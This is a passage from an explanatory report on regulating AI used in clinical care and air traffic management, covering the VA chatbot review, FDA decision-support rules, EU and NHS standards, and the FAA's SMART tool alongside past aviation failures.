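VA OIG called the comparison with a search engine flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chatbot combines and transforms what it receives into new text, such as a record of a patient's visit. The difference affects how easily a doctor can check the result. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page and read it in full. A doctor who reads a drafted note has to go back to the conversation to find out what the draft omits. (During the review, neither chatbot could even search the web. VA has since switched on web search for Copilot Chat.)

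The inspectors' best argument was that VA considers a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, high-impact but had not classified the chatbots that way. The scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, and most of the clinical prompts in the shared collection asked the chatbots to do much the same job.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use | Drafts a note from the conversation it hears | Draft a note, a summary or anything else from the text that staff supply |
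| VA's classification at the time of the review | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing | Before deployment | No central evaluation of clinical prompts or their output |
| Monitoring | Continuing, for performance and harmful effects | No means of measuring clinical use or detecting patterns of error |
| Training | Training and assessment suited to a high-impact tool | General training, with optional tips on prompts |
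| Oversight | Additional human oversight and accountability | Mainly the responsibility of each user |

The inspectors didn't report how well the Scribe's controls work, so the table can't show which tool is safer in practice. It does show that VA was able to apply the controls to an AI tool that drafts notes. VA was still piloting the Scribe at the time and could perhaps have claimed the exemption for pilots, but applied the safeguards anyway. That exemption covers only trials of limited scale, so a wider rollout wouldn't qualify.

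VA's inconsistency doesn't prove that the chatbots are high-impact, since VA might have been too strict with the Scribe. Whether they are high-impact depends on how they're used. A clinician who asks a chatbot to draft a note on a visit she has just conducted can check the draft against her memory. If she checks carefully, then under OPM's reading, the AI probably isn't a principal basis for her decisions that day. But the next doctor to open the record wasn't at the visit. If the note omits a bad reaction to a drug, that doctor may rely on the AI's text and prescribe the drug again.

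Summaries are even harder for VA to defend. A doctor usually asks for a summary of a long record to avoid reading all of it. An independent review would require reading it all, which would remove most of the benefit. If the doctor changes a prescription because of the summary alone, the AI's output is a principal basis for treatment on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They said this wasn't high-impact because they didn't use AI as the principal basis for decisions. Their use supports VA's view that a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-impact in itself. They also confirmed that the output matched the source material, and they used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated. VA hadn't arranged that kind of preparation for clinicians' prompts.

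The sensible solution is to label uses instead of products, which M-25-21 allows. OMB tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output, and applies the rules to a system's AI functions instead of the whole system. VA could treat clinical notes and record summaries as high-impact, but not emails or meeting minutes. That would address much of the concern about delay, because most VA employees could carry on as before. VA would still need a way to enforce the distinction, since users type both kinds of request into the same text box.

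VA already classifies another chatbot as high-impact, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). That chatbot is on VA's public website and helps veterans find information and complete tasks. The classification may be justified, because a veteran asking about benefits has no expert to check the answer. But it shows that VA doesn't regard helping people find information as harmless in every setting.

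### Whether any patient came to harm

Neither of the Inspector General's documents identifies a patient whom the chatbots harmed. The inspectors looked for mentions of AI in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where VHA staff record errors and near misses, and found none. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year.

That result is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't identify which records AI had helped to write. The patient safety centre's lead for AI told the inspectors that a manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient, without noting that AI was involved. The search doesn't show that hidden injuries exist either, and the Inspector General's finding is about a risk that VA couldn't measure.

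The patient safety centre had anticipated part of the problem, and in 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes. The agencies had not formally decided by the time of the review. The centre's AI lead had also tried to contact the office in charge of digital health, but reported only one meeting about AI.

Inspector General Cheryl Mason told WMAR-2 News that each medical professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

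### What VA has agreed to do

The June report made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA:

1. Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should be adapted for the chatbots.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

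VA agreed with the first recommendation "in principle" and with the other two outright. The second recommendation is milder than the criticism that led to it, because VA OIG asked VA only to evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards. VA could comply by studying the question and deciding not to adapt them.

In its May 19 reply, VA promised more than that. A working group is to write guidance requiring performance tests, impact assessments and continuing monitoring for general-purpose AI tools when staff use them for clinical work. These are several of OMB's minimum practices, though VA does not call them that. The guidance will also set penalties for staff who misuse the tools. Penalties might discourage careless use, but they could also make people reluctant to report that a chatbot contributed to a mistake.

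The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact uses. VA didn't say in its reply whether it would restrict clinical use of the chatbots in the meantime.

VA made some changes more quickly. After the January warning, it gave the patient safety centre a place on the subcommittee that assesses VHA's AI. The centre has written safety information for the launch of new AI tools, and it plans to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system. The category should help when staff know that an AI was involved, but not when a colleague pasted an AI-written note into the record months earlier, because VA's reply included no specific plan to mark AI-written text in patients' records.

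### What the inventory reveals

VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 AI uses, of which 215 are high-impact. According to MeriTalk, 138 of the 367 are deployed, 21 are in pilots, 136 are still in development or acquisition, and 72 have been discontinued. Military Times incorrectly describes all 367 as operating. VA had deployed 90 of the high-impact uses by April.

For each deployed high-impact use, the inventory records whether VA has carried out steps such as testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and staff training. Auditors and journalists can then ask VA about any entry that is false or missing. VA says it monitors these uses continuously and stops any it can't bring into compliance.

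The inventory gives less information about how well the tools work. For example, VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that fills in answers on forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and says the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If the percentage means that 98.12% of forms were correct, about 3,400 were wrong. The entry doesn't show how serious those errors were or how many of them staff corrected.

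The number of uses is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. VA GPT, with its tens of thousands of users, can take up one line of the inventory, just like a device in a single clinic. VA has to document the minimum practices only for uses that it labels high-impact, so the inventory gives the least assurance about a tool that VA has wrongly left unlabelled.

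## Medical device rules and hospital safety standards

Memorandum M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not private hospitals or the companies that make medical AI. Their obligations under US law depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and has to report serious injuries afterwards. If it isn't, each hospital decides how thoroughly to check it.

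### When software that gives advice is a device

Software for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, known as clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
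2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or recommends decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and its user is a health care professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

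The first two criteria concern the software's input data. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. FDA accepts that medical information and patterns lie on a continuum.

The fourth criterion matters most for AI that writes instructions. Two of FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on what its maker discloses. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies can be exempt if it gives the clinician the full studies, the reason for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in the same way is a device if it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the closest matches.

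An official said at a March briefing that an LLM can also qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to review its advice independently (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). That may be hard to achieve, because an LLM can cite a genuine guideline that doesn't support its answer.

The fourth criterion also depends on what the maker intends and provides rather than on what clinicians actually do. FDA may ask for usability tests if it doubts that clinicians can review the advice, but it recommends no particular test. The trial in Pakistan suggests that clinicians won't reliably catch errors in advice just because they can review it.

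### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. It didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The four statutory criteria stayed the same, but FDA changed how it applies them.

FDA still considers that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails criterion 3. The main change is that FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

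Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. They had a reasonable case against the requirement to offer several options, since a tool has to include bad ones when only one is right. However, FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and the tool's maker first judges what qualifies. Even in the antibiotic example, two good doctors might choose different drugs.

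Software that benefits from this policy is still legally a device. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that FDA can withdraw the leniency from a product or a whole category. Makers therefore have a reason to keep evidence that their software's advice is sound.

FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4. The new policy excuses only a failure of criterion 3, so tools for urgent decisions stay under the device rules even if they give the one right answer.

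### Four cases

The table applies the criteria to four invented tools. FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a real decision would depend on the details of the product.

| Tool | Probable status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts a note of a medical visit | Not a device if it only records the visit | The note adds a diagnosis or treatment of its own |
| Software lists treatment options from a guideline | Exempt | The software hides its sources or how it matched them to the patient |
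| An AI tells a nurse to run a drug at 8 ml an hour, a rate tailored to the patient | A device, and FDA would probably enforce the rules | Only one rate is clinically appropriate, and the nurse can review the reason for it |
| An AI tells a team which drug to give a collapsing patient | A device under full enforcement | The team has more time than the maker assumed |

The note-drafting chatbot may not need the exemption for decision support, because the Cures Act separately excludes some software for administrative work and electronic patient records. But the exclusion for records doesn't cover software that interprets them for diagnosis or treatment, and it is unclear when a summary becomes an interpretation. Leaving a drug reaction out of a summary as unimportant is a clinical judgement, even if the maker calls the chatbot a writing aid.

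Whether the device rules apply also depends on the maker's stated purpose. A general-purpose chatbot not sold for medical use can fall outside the rules even when clinicians use it for notes, as they do in VA hospitals.

The list of guideline options is the clearest case. FDA gives a similar example for kidney failure, in which the software identifies the guideline, shows how the patient's details match its criteria and reports any missing information, which could alert the clinician to an unrecorded allergy, for example.

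The infusion instruction is the hardest case and the closest to an AI-guided procedure. FDA counts nurses as health care professionals, and it says software that suggests several intravenous fluids based on daily blood tests may be exempt. Software that gives one rate for one drug fails criterion 3 because that is a specific treatment instruction. Its maker could argue that FDA's new leniency applies because the hospital's protocol allows only one rate for a patient of that weight.

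That argument would be stronger if the nurse could question the rate. Many of the examples where the FDA is lenient involve a professional who reviews and revises the output, but a nurse often carries out an order she has no authority to change. She may also lack the training to judge the studies behind a dose, in which case the software fails criterion 4 as well. If the AI processed the signal from a continuous heart monitor, it would also fail criterion 1.

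The emergency tool fails criterion 4 because nobody has time to review its advice. FDA gives similar examples, including sepsis alarms and software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. It is less clear how much time is enough. FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device, but FDA staff said in March that not every 24-hour prediction fails the criterion, and that use in intensive care doesn't by itself determine whether software fails. A tool that its maker intends for routine planning might also be used in an emergency, whatever its label says.

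### What a device maker has to show

Most makers of new devices have to show the FDA that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Riskier or more novel products need more evidence. In their safety work, makers commonly use two international standards that the FDA recognises, ISO 14971 for managing risk and IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining software.

Under ISO 14971, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe it, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A manufacturer following the standard identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, chooses controls and verifies them, then judges the risk that remains. The manufacturer continues to collect information after the device goes on sale.

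Suppose the infusion AI mistakes pounds for kilograms. A patient who weighs 80 kg, or 176 pounds, would get a rate of 17.6 ml an hour instead of 8. Suppose also that this happens once in 2,000 instructions, that the pump's dose limit misses one such error in ten, and that one in 20 missed errors injures a patient. The probability of injury per instruction is then 1/2,000 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 1 in 400,000. At a million instructions a year, the error would injure two or three patients annually. ISO 14971 doesn't specify whether that is acceptable, so the maker has to set its own criteria and justify them.

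The first of these numbers is difficult to estimate for an LLM, since supporting a claim of 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean trials. IEC 62304 avoids part of this problem when it grades software. Engineers assume that the software will fail, and grade it by the worst harm that could follow despite safeguards outside the software:

- **Class A:** no injury.
- **Class B:** an injury that isn't serious.
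- **Class C:** death or serious injury.

The infusion AI would be in class C unless an independent safeguard, such as the pump's dose limit, reduced the risk enough. A higher class requires more documentation of design and testing.

IEC 62304 also covers software components that the device maker didn't develop under the standard. The maker has to identify the version, state what the component must do and check its known faults. This works for an ordinary code library, but no LLM supplier can list all the questions its model gets wrong. FDA has suggested confidential files in which LLM developers could voluntarily describe their models to the agency, according to MedTech Dive.

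The FDA's version of an advance change plan is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for a change that stays within the approved plan.

FDA's quality rules suit a scheduled update better than a gradual decline in performance. A design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative AI device can get worse without any specific change, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

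MedTech Dive reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. In August, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. Comments are due by October 19, 2026.

The paper proposes judging risk by what the AI does and by the consequences of a wrong output. A list of options would probably count as "non-directive", and the infusion instruction as "action directing". FDA is also considering tests modelled on medical training, which would start with benchmarks and then check the AI on real or simulated patients.

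More controversially, the FDA may accept less certainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could get useful tools to patients sooner, but some patients would be affected by errors that testing before sale had missed. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

### What the hospital has to do

A device can pass FDA review and still fail in a hospital where staff record weights differently. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry, published voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Unlike the device rules, it covers every kind of health AI, including software that writes notes.

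It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. For the infusion AI, a hospital would ask the maker how it tested the tool, check the tool with local patients, and monitor it after each update. The hospital would also send anonymized error reports to an independent body that could spot the same fault at other hospitals.

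The two organisations advise hospitals to monitor tools more often if the tools more directly influence decisions about patients, and say that hospitals can check documentation tools periodically. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it could lead hospitals to underestimate the risk of note-drafting software, because the next doctor may base a prescription on the note.

Many hospitals would struggle to follow the guidance. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias. These figures predate the guidance, so they don't measure compliance with it. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital may have nobody qualified to do these checks.

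When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission planned a voluntary certification programme for 2026 but hadn't made the guidance a condition of accreditation. Courts may still consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital should have tested the tool, and a hospital that couldn't afford the tests might then be liable.

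England has stricter requirements on paper. Two mandatory National Health Service (NHS) standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to produce a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the software to produce its own. Each must also keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who takes responsibility for the safety work.

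The second safety case can catch hazards that the supplier can't see. The infusion AI's supplier could show that the software calculates the right rate from a patient's weight, but only the hospital would know that its emergency staff often estimate weights because patients can't stand on a scale. Similarly, the shipyard knew about the bypass line, but the pump's maker didn't.

The standards help only if organisations follow them. A 2025 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, based on freedom-of-information requests, found that most of the digital tools NHS organisations reported using lacked complete safety documentation. A tool with missing documents may still be safe, but outsiders can't check the argument for its safety. NHS England has begun reviewing both standards, whose 2018 versions predate LLM chatbots.

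Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI tools that draft notes, software that summarises with generative AI is probably a medical device, while software that only transcribes speech may not be.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, so even the list of guideline options could require one. The EU AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if it is a device that needs such an assessment, or a safety component of such a device. It also classes AI that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk.

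Makers of high-risk AI must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the act expressly mentions. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the AI, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties don't yet apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to listed uses such as emergency triage from 2 December 2027. The existing device rules apply in the meantime. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing most of the act's direct requirements for medical devices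 and relying mainly on device law. This would reduce duplicate paperwork but could weaken the rules specific to AI.

### Lighter or stricter regulation

Supporters of lighter rules can argue that delay harms patients too. In Wu and colleagues' medical test, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any AI system they tried. Slow approval could also keep an old model in use after a better one becomes available. Patients also can't benefit from products that are withdrawn. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey of device makers by three German industry bodies, in which 91% of respondents gave certification costs as a reason for discontinuing products in the EU, though those bodies represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

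Also, clinicians are already responsible for their decisions, and nobody expects FDA to approve every textbook they read. This is a good argument for exempting the list of guideline options, because a doctor can compare it with the guideline itself. It is a much weaker argument for exempting the infusion instruction, because a nurse who sees only one rate has nothing to compare it with.

Supporters of stricter rules point out that light regulation leaves hospitals to evaluate AI products themselves. Palmieri and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for thousands of hospitals to evaluate the same product separately. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of testing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does the same for AI. FDA would need a much larger budget to do so. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories instead, but the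 Trump administration opposes it. Critics also fear that a group with so many industry members would favour dominant vendors.

Clear exemptions can also affect what companies choose to build. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies were waiting for clearer rules. If a company sells an administrative aid instead of a diagnostic tool, patients may be safer, but they also miss the benefits of a better, properly tested tool.

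Regulators could close the largest gap in the US exemption without treating every exempt tool as a device. They could require makers to plant errors in their software's advice, test it on typical users under realistic time pressure, and publish the share of errors the users caught. The similar test in Pakistan needed only 44 physicians. Such a requirement would cost far less than a full device review and would show whether clinicians who can review the advice actually do so.

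## Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also relies on people to review the advice of its new AI tool. The reviewers are traffic managers, who work out how many flights an airport or a sector (a block of airspace) can take over the next few hours, and delay or reroute the rest. Controllers have the separate job of keeping aircraft apart. Each one watches a sector and tells pilots when to turn, climb or slow down. High-altitude jets normally have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

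Traffic managers have long used planning software. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes one such tool, which helped them plan the flow of arrivals into busy airspace. The FAA's new tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is also mainly for traffic managers.

### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will form and suggest other routes or departure times. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive rather than generative AI, so its typical mistake would be a wrong forecast, not an invented instruction. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells similar software to airlines, is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The contract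 also covers the replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic-flow system, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

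The FAA's plans for the tool have changed several times. FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that it would start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, but on September 21, 2026, the FAA launched it around Washington's three main airports. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* describes its first use as rescheduling flights after bad weather. However, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said on launch day that the agency was already making "subtle trajectory changes", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

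On November 10, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centers that control high-altitude traffic. Three weeks later, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines to help them choose routes for their flight plans (MeriTalk, *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the country's traffic SMART now affects.

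### What the FAA has reported about testing

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between the launch and the national expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Over those 50 days, that amounts to three or four rerouted flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons.

These benefits are modest, and they aren't measures of safety. The figures leave out how many suggestions staff rejected, how often the forecasts were wrong, and whether any sector became busier than planned. Even if all 180 flights had gone without a safety problem, the result would be consistent, by the 3/*n* rule, with a problem rate as high as one flight in 60.

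According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford said in May, before the FAA awarded the contract, that three competing vendors had built digital twins, which are computer simulations of the airspace. He said all three matched how the airspace works at "about a 96% confidence level". He didn't explain the percentage in the remarks CAPA quotes. If it meant that 96% of traffic forecasts were right, a tool that made 1,000 forecasts a day would get an average of 40 wrong each day. The errors would probably fall mostly on stormy days, when planners need the forecasts most.

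The FAA had planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days but expanded it on day 50. According to Davis, officials said that phased testing, staff training and assessments came first. Bedford said that aviation companies wanted to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. That is a sensible reason to widen a trial, since good advice around Washington is weak evidence that the tool will give good advice around Denver. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready, Bedford said that the agency had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems. MeriTalk reports that he named no benchmark. The FAA may have set an unpublished pass mark before the trial, but nobody outside the agency can check whether SMART met it.

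### The dispute over the rollout

The FAA and its vendor argue that people make the decisions. "The machine never makes a decision," the vendor's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". The FAA and the vendor also stress that its purpose is to reduce delays, and most bad route suggestions would waste only time and fuel. Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed in Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), played down the danger because controllers will still keep aircraft apart. He doubts, however, that SMART will do much about the shortage of controllers.

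SMART may still affect safety. The FAA's one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that "SMART helps them do that." Bad flow advice could therefore make a controller's job harder.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. He said the agency was treating his constituents as "guinea pigs" and that he had been told controllers were neither consulted on SMART's design nor trained to use it (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by October 2 he had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of his worries.

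A week later, Beyer co-led a letter asking the FAA to pause the tool. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes him asking for feedback from controllers and "independently verified testing", with the findings made public. His position is reasonably consistent, since learning that SMART doesn't direct aircraft is a reason to worry less but doesn't replace test results.

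The controllers' union said that it had no part in "the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so couldn't judge the effect on its members. The FAA may therefore have missed some of controllers' practical knowledge, such as which sectors become unmanageable when a thunderstorm blocks one corner, though the union's absence isn't evidence that the tool is dangerous.

Some of the companies that want SMART were also uneasy about the timetable. Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, said operators were telling the agency "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. The main airline trade group still praised the launch, and United's chief executive said SMART could cut delays more than anything in decades if it works as the airline hopes.

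Criticism continued after the expansion. In a November 24 letter, two dozen House Democrats cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who objected to the pace. The agency declined to comment, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The reports are unproven, but if they are true, the FAA has discouraged the people most likely to notice a bad forecast from reporting it.

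### From a wrong forecast to an overloaded controller

The average number of aircraft in a sector equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there. Suppose that 60 flights an hour enter a sector and take 12 minutes to cross it. One arrives each minute, so the controller has about 12 aircraft to watch. Suppose also that she can safely handle 18. (All these figures are invented.)

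SMART predicts that a storm will clear by four o'clock and suggests sending another 20 flights an hour through the sector. At 80 flights an hour, the controller would have 16 aircraft at once, which is within her limit. But the storm stays, and pilots fly around it, so each crossing takes 18 minutes. She now has 80/60 × 18, or 24 aircraft. Without the extra flights, she would have had 18.

A controller's work grows faster than the number of aircraft she handles. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs that could conflict, while 24 form 276. If she divided her attention equally among 24 aircraft, each would get 2.5 seconds a minute, instead of the 5 it would get with 12. With 24, she is more likely to miss a wrong read-back or notice a conflict late, even though SMART hasn't commanded any aircraft and nobody has given a pilot a dangerous instruction.

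Existing forecasts can fail in the same way. Bedford told the subcommittee that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He argued that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners route flights around the storm. If SMART's forecasts are better than the current ones, SMART should prevent more overloads than it causes. The FAA could test whether the forecasts are better without affecting any flights, by running both systems on recorded data and comparing their forecasts with the traffic that followed.

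The specialists in Washington, the command center and the local facility can each reject a bad plan. Their reviews are not independent, though, if all three groups look at the same forecast, and automation bias could make the third group less critical of a plan that the other two have passed. A local manager's review is most useful when she has information that SMART lacks, for instance that two controllers have just gone home sick.

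As four o'clock approaches, staff can also see that the storm hasn't moved. They can hold departures on the ground, slow incoming traffic, or split the sector between two controllers. These safeguards work regardless of what SMART predicted. However, splitting a sector requires an extra controller, and the FAA is short thousands of certified controllers. Turning flights away also sends them into neighbouring sectors, which may already be full because of the same storm.

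### Conflict and collision alerts

If a controller misses two aircraft on converging paths, conflict alert software on the ground should warn her. It projects each aircraft's track forward and sounds an alarm when two would come too close. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so software that projects tracks two minutes ahead would warn her when they were about 32 nautical miles apart.

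Software that predicts further ahead gives the controller more time but causes more false alarms. For example, a jet may be climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If the software extrapolates the climb, it predicts a collision, even though the pilot is about to level off. Waiting to see whether the pilot levels off would avoid the false alarm but would delay the warning when the danger is real.

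Airliners also carry their own collision-avoidance system, TCAS. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. At cruising altitude, it tells the pilots to climb or descend when that time falls to about 35 seconds. The two head-on jets would then be about 9 miles apart. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS doesn't use SMART's forecast or the controller's screen, so it can work when both have failed.

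TCAS and control tower conflict alerts both have limits. TCAS doesn't give climb or descend commands close to the ground, where a sudden descent could be fatal. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National, killing 67 people. A conflict alert was sounding in the control tower about 20 seconds before the impact.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

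The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows what can happen when an automated system and a person disagree. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) told the same crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

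The controller didn't know which commands TCAS had given either crew. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through to him. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation body, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

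SMART couldn't cause the same conflict, because it doesn't instruct pilots. Human decisions already take priority, since a local facility can refuse its suggestions and pilots fly the route that controllers clear. An airline might still use SMART to plan a short route through a sector whose manager has refused extra traffic, and the flight would then have to wait or take a longer route. It is less clear who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. Lawmakers asked the FAA that question in October, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*.

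Überlingen also shows that safeguards that exist on paper may be unavailable when they are needed. Zurich nominally had a second controller, an alert and a telephone. Anyone who assesses the safety of SMART on the assumption that a controller will always have time to fix a bad plan needs to consider the nights when she is alone and the equipment is down.

### When the backup fails too

Britain's air traffic service, NATS, lost its automatic flight-plan processing on 28 August 2023 because of the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route contained two waypoints with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. While looking for the part of the route that crossed British airspace, the software matched the wrong waypoint and couldn't process the result. It stopped to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup took over, read the same plan and stopped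 as well.

Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted traffic for hours. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, but controllers kept airborne aircraft safely apart.

The software had processed about 15 million flight plans before this one. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supported a failure rate below 1 in 5 million, which was a fair estimate. The mistake was to expect an identical backup to help. A backup that set the strange plan aside and processed the next one would have kept the system running.

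The United States also had two failures while the FAA was introducing SMART. Texas Public Radio reports that the first happened on launch day. The second was a nationwide stop on departures. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) describes Bedford's explanation of it to the House subcommittee.

| Failure | What went wrong first | Why the backup didn't help |
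|---|---|---|
| Britain, 28 August 2023 | The software couldn't interpret a flight plan | The backup ran the same software on the same plan |
| US Northeast, September 21, 2026 | A circuit blew at a Philadelphia facility | A construction crew had accidentally cut the backup line |
| Whole US, November 13, 2026 | A contractor forced through a router change on a faulty fibre line | The change set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line |

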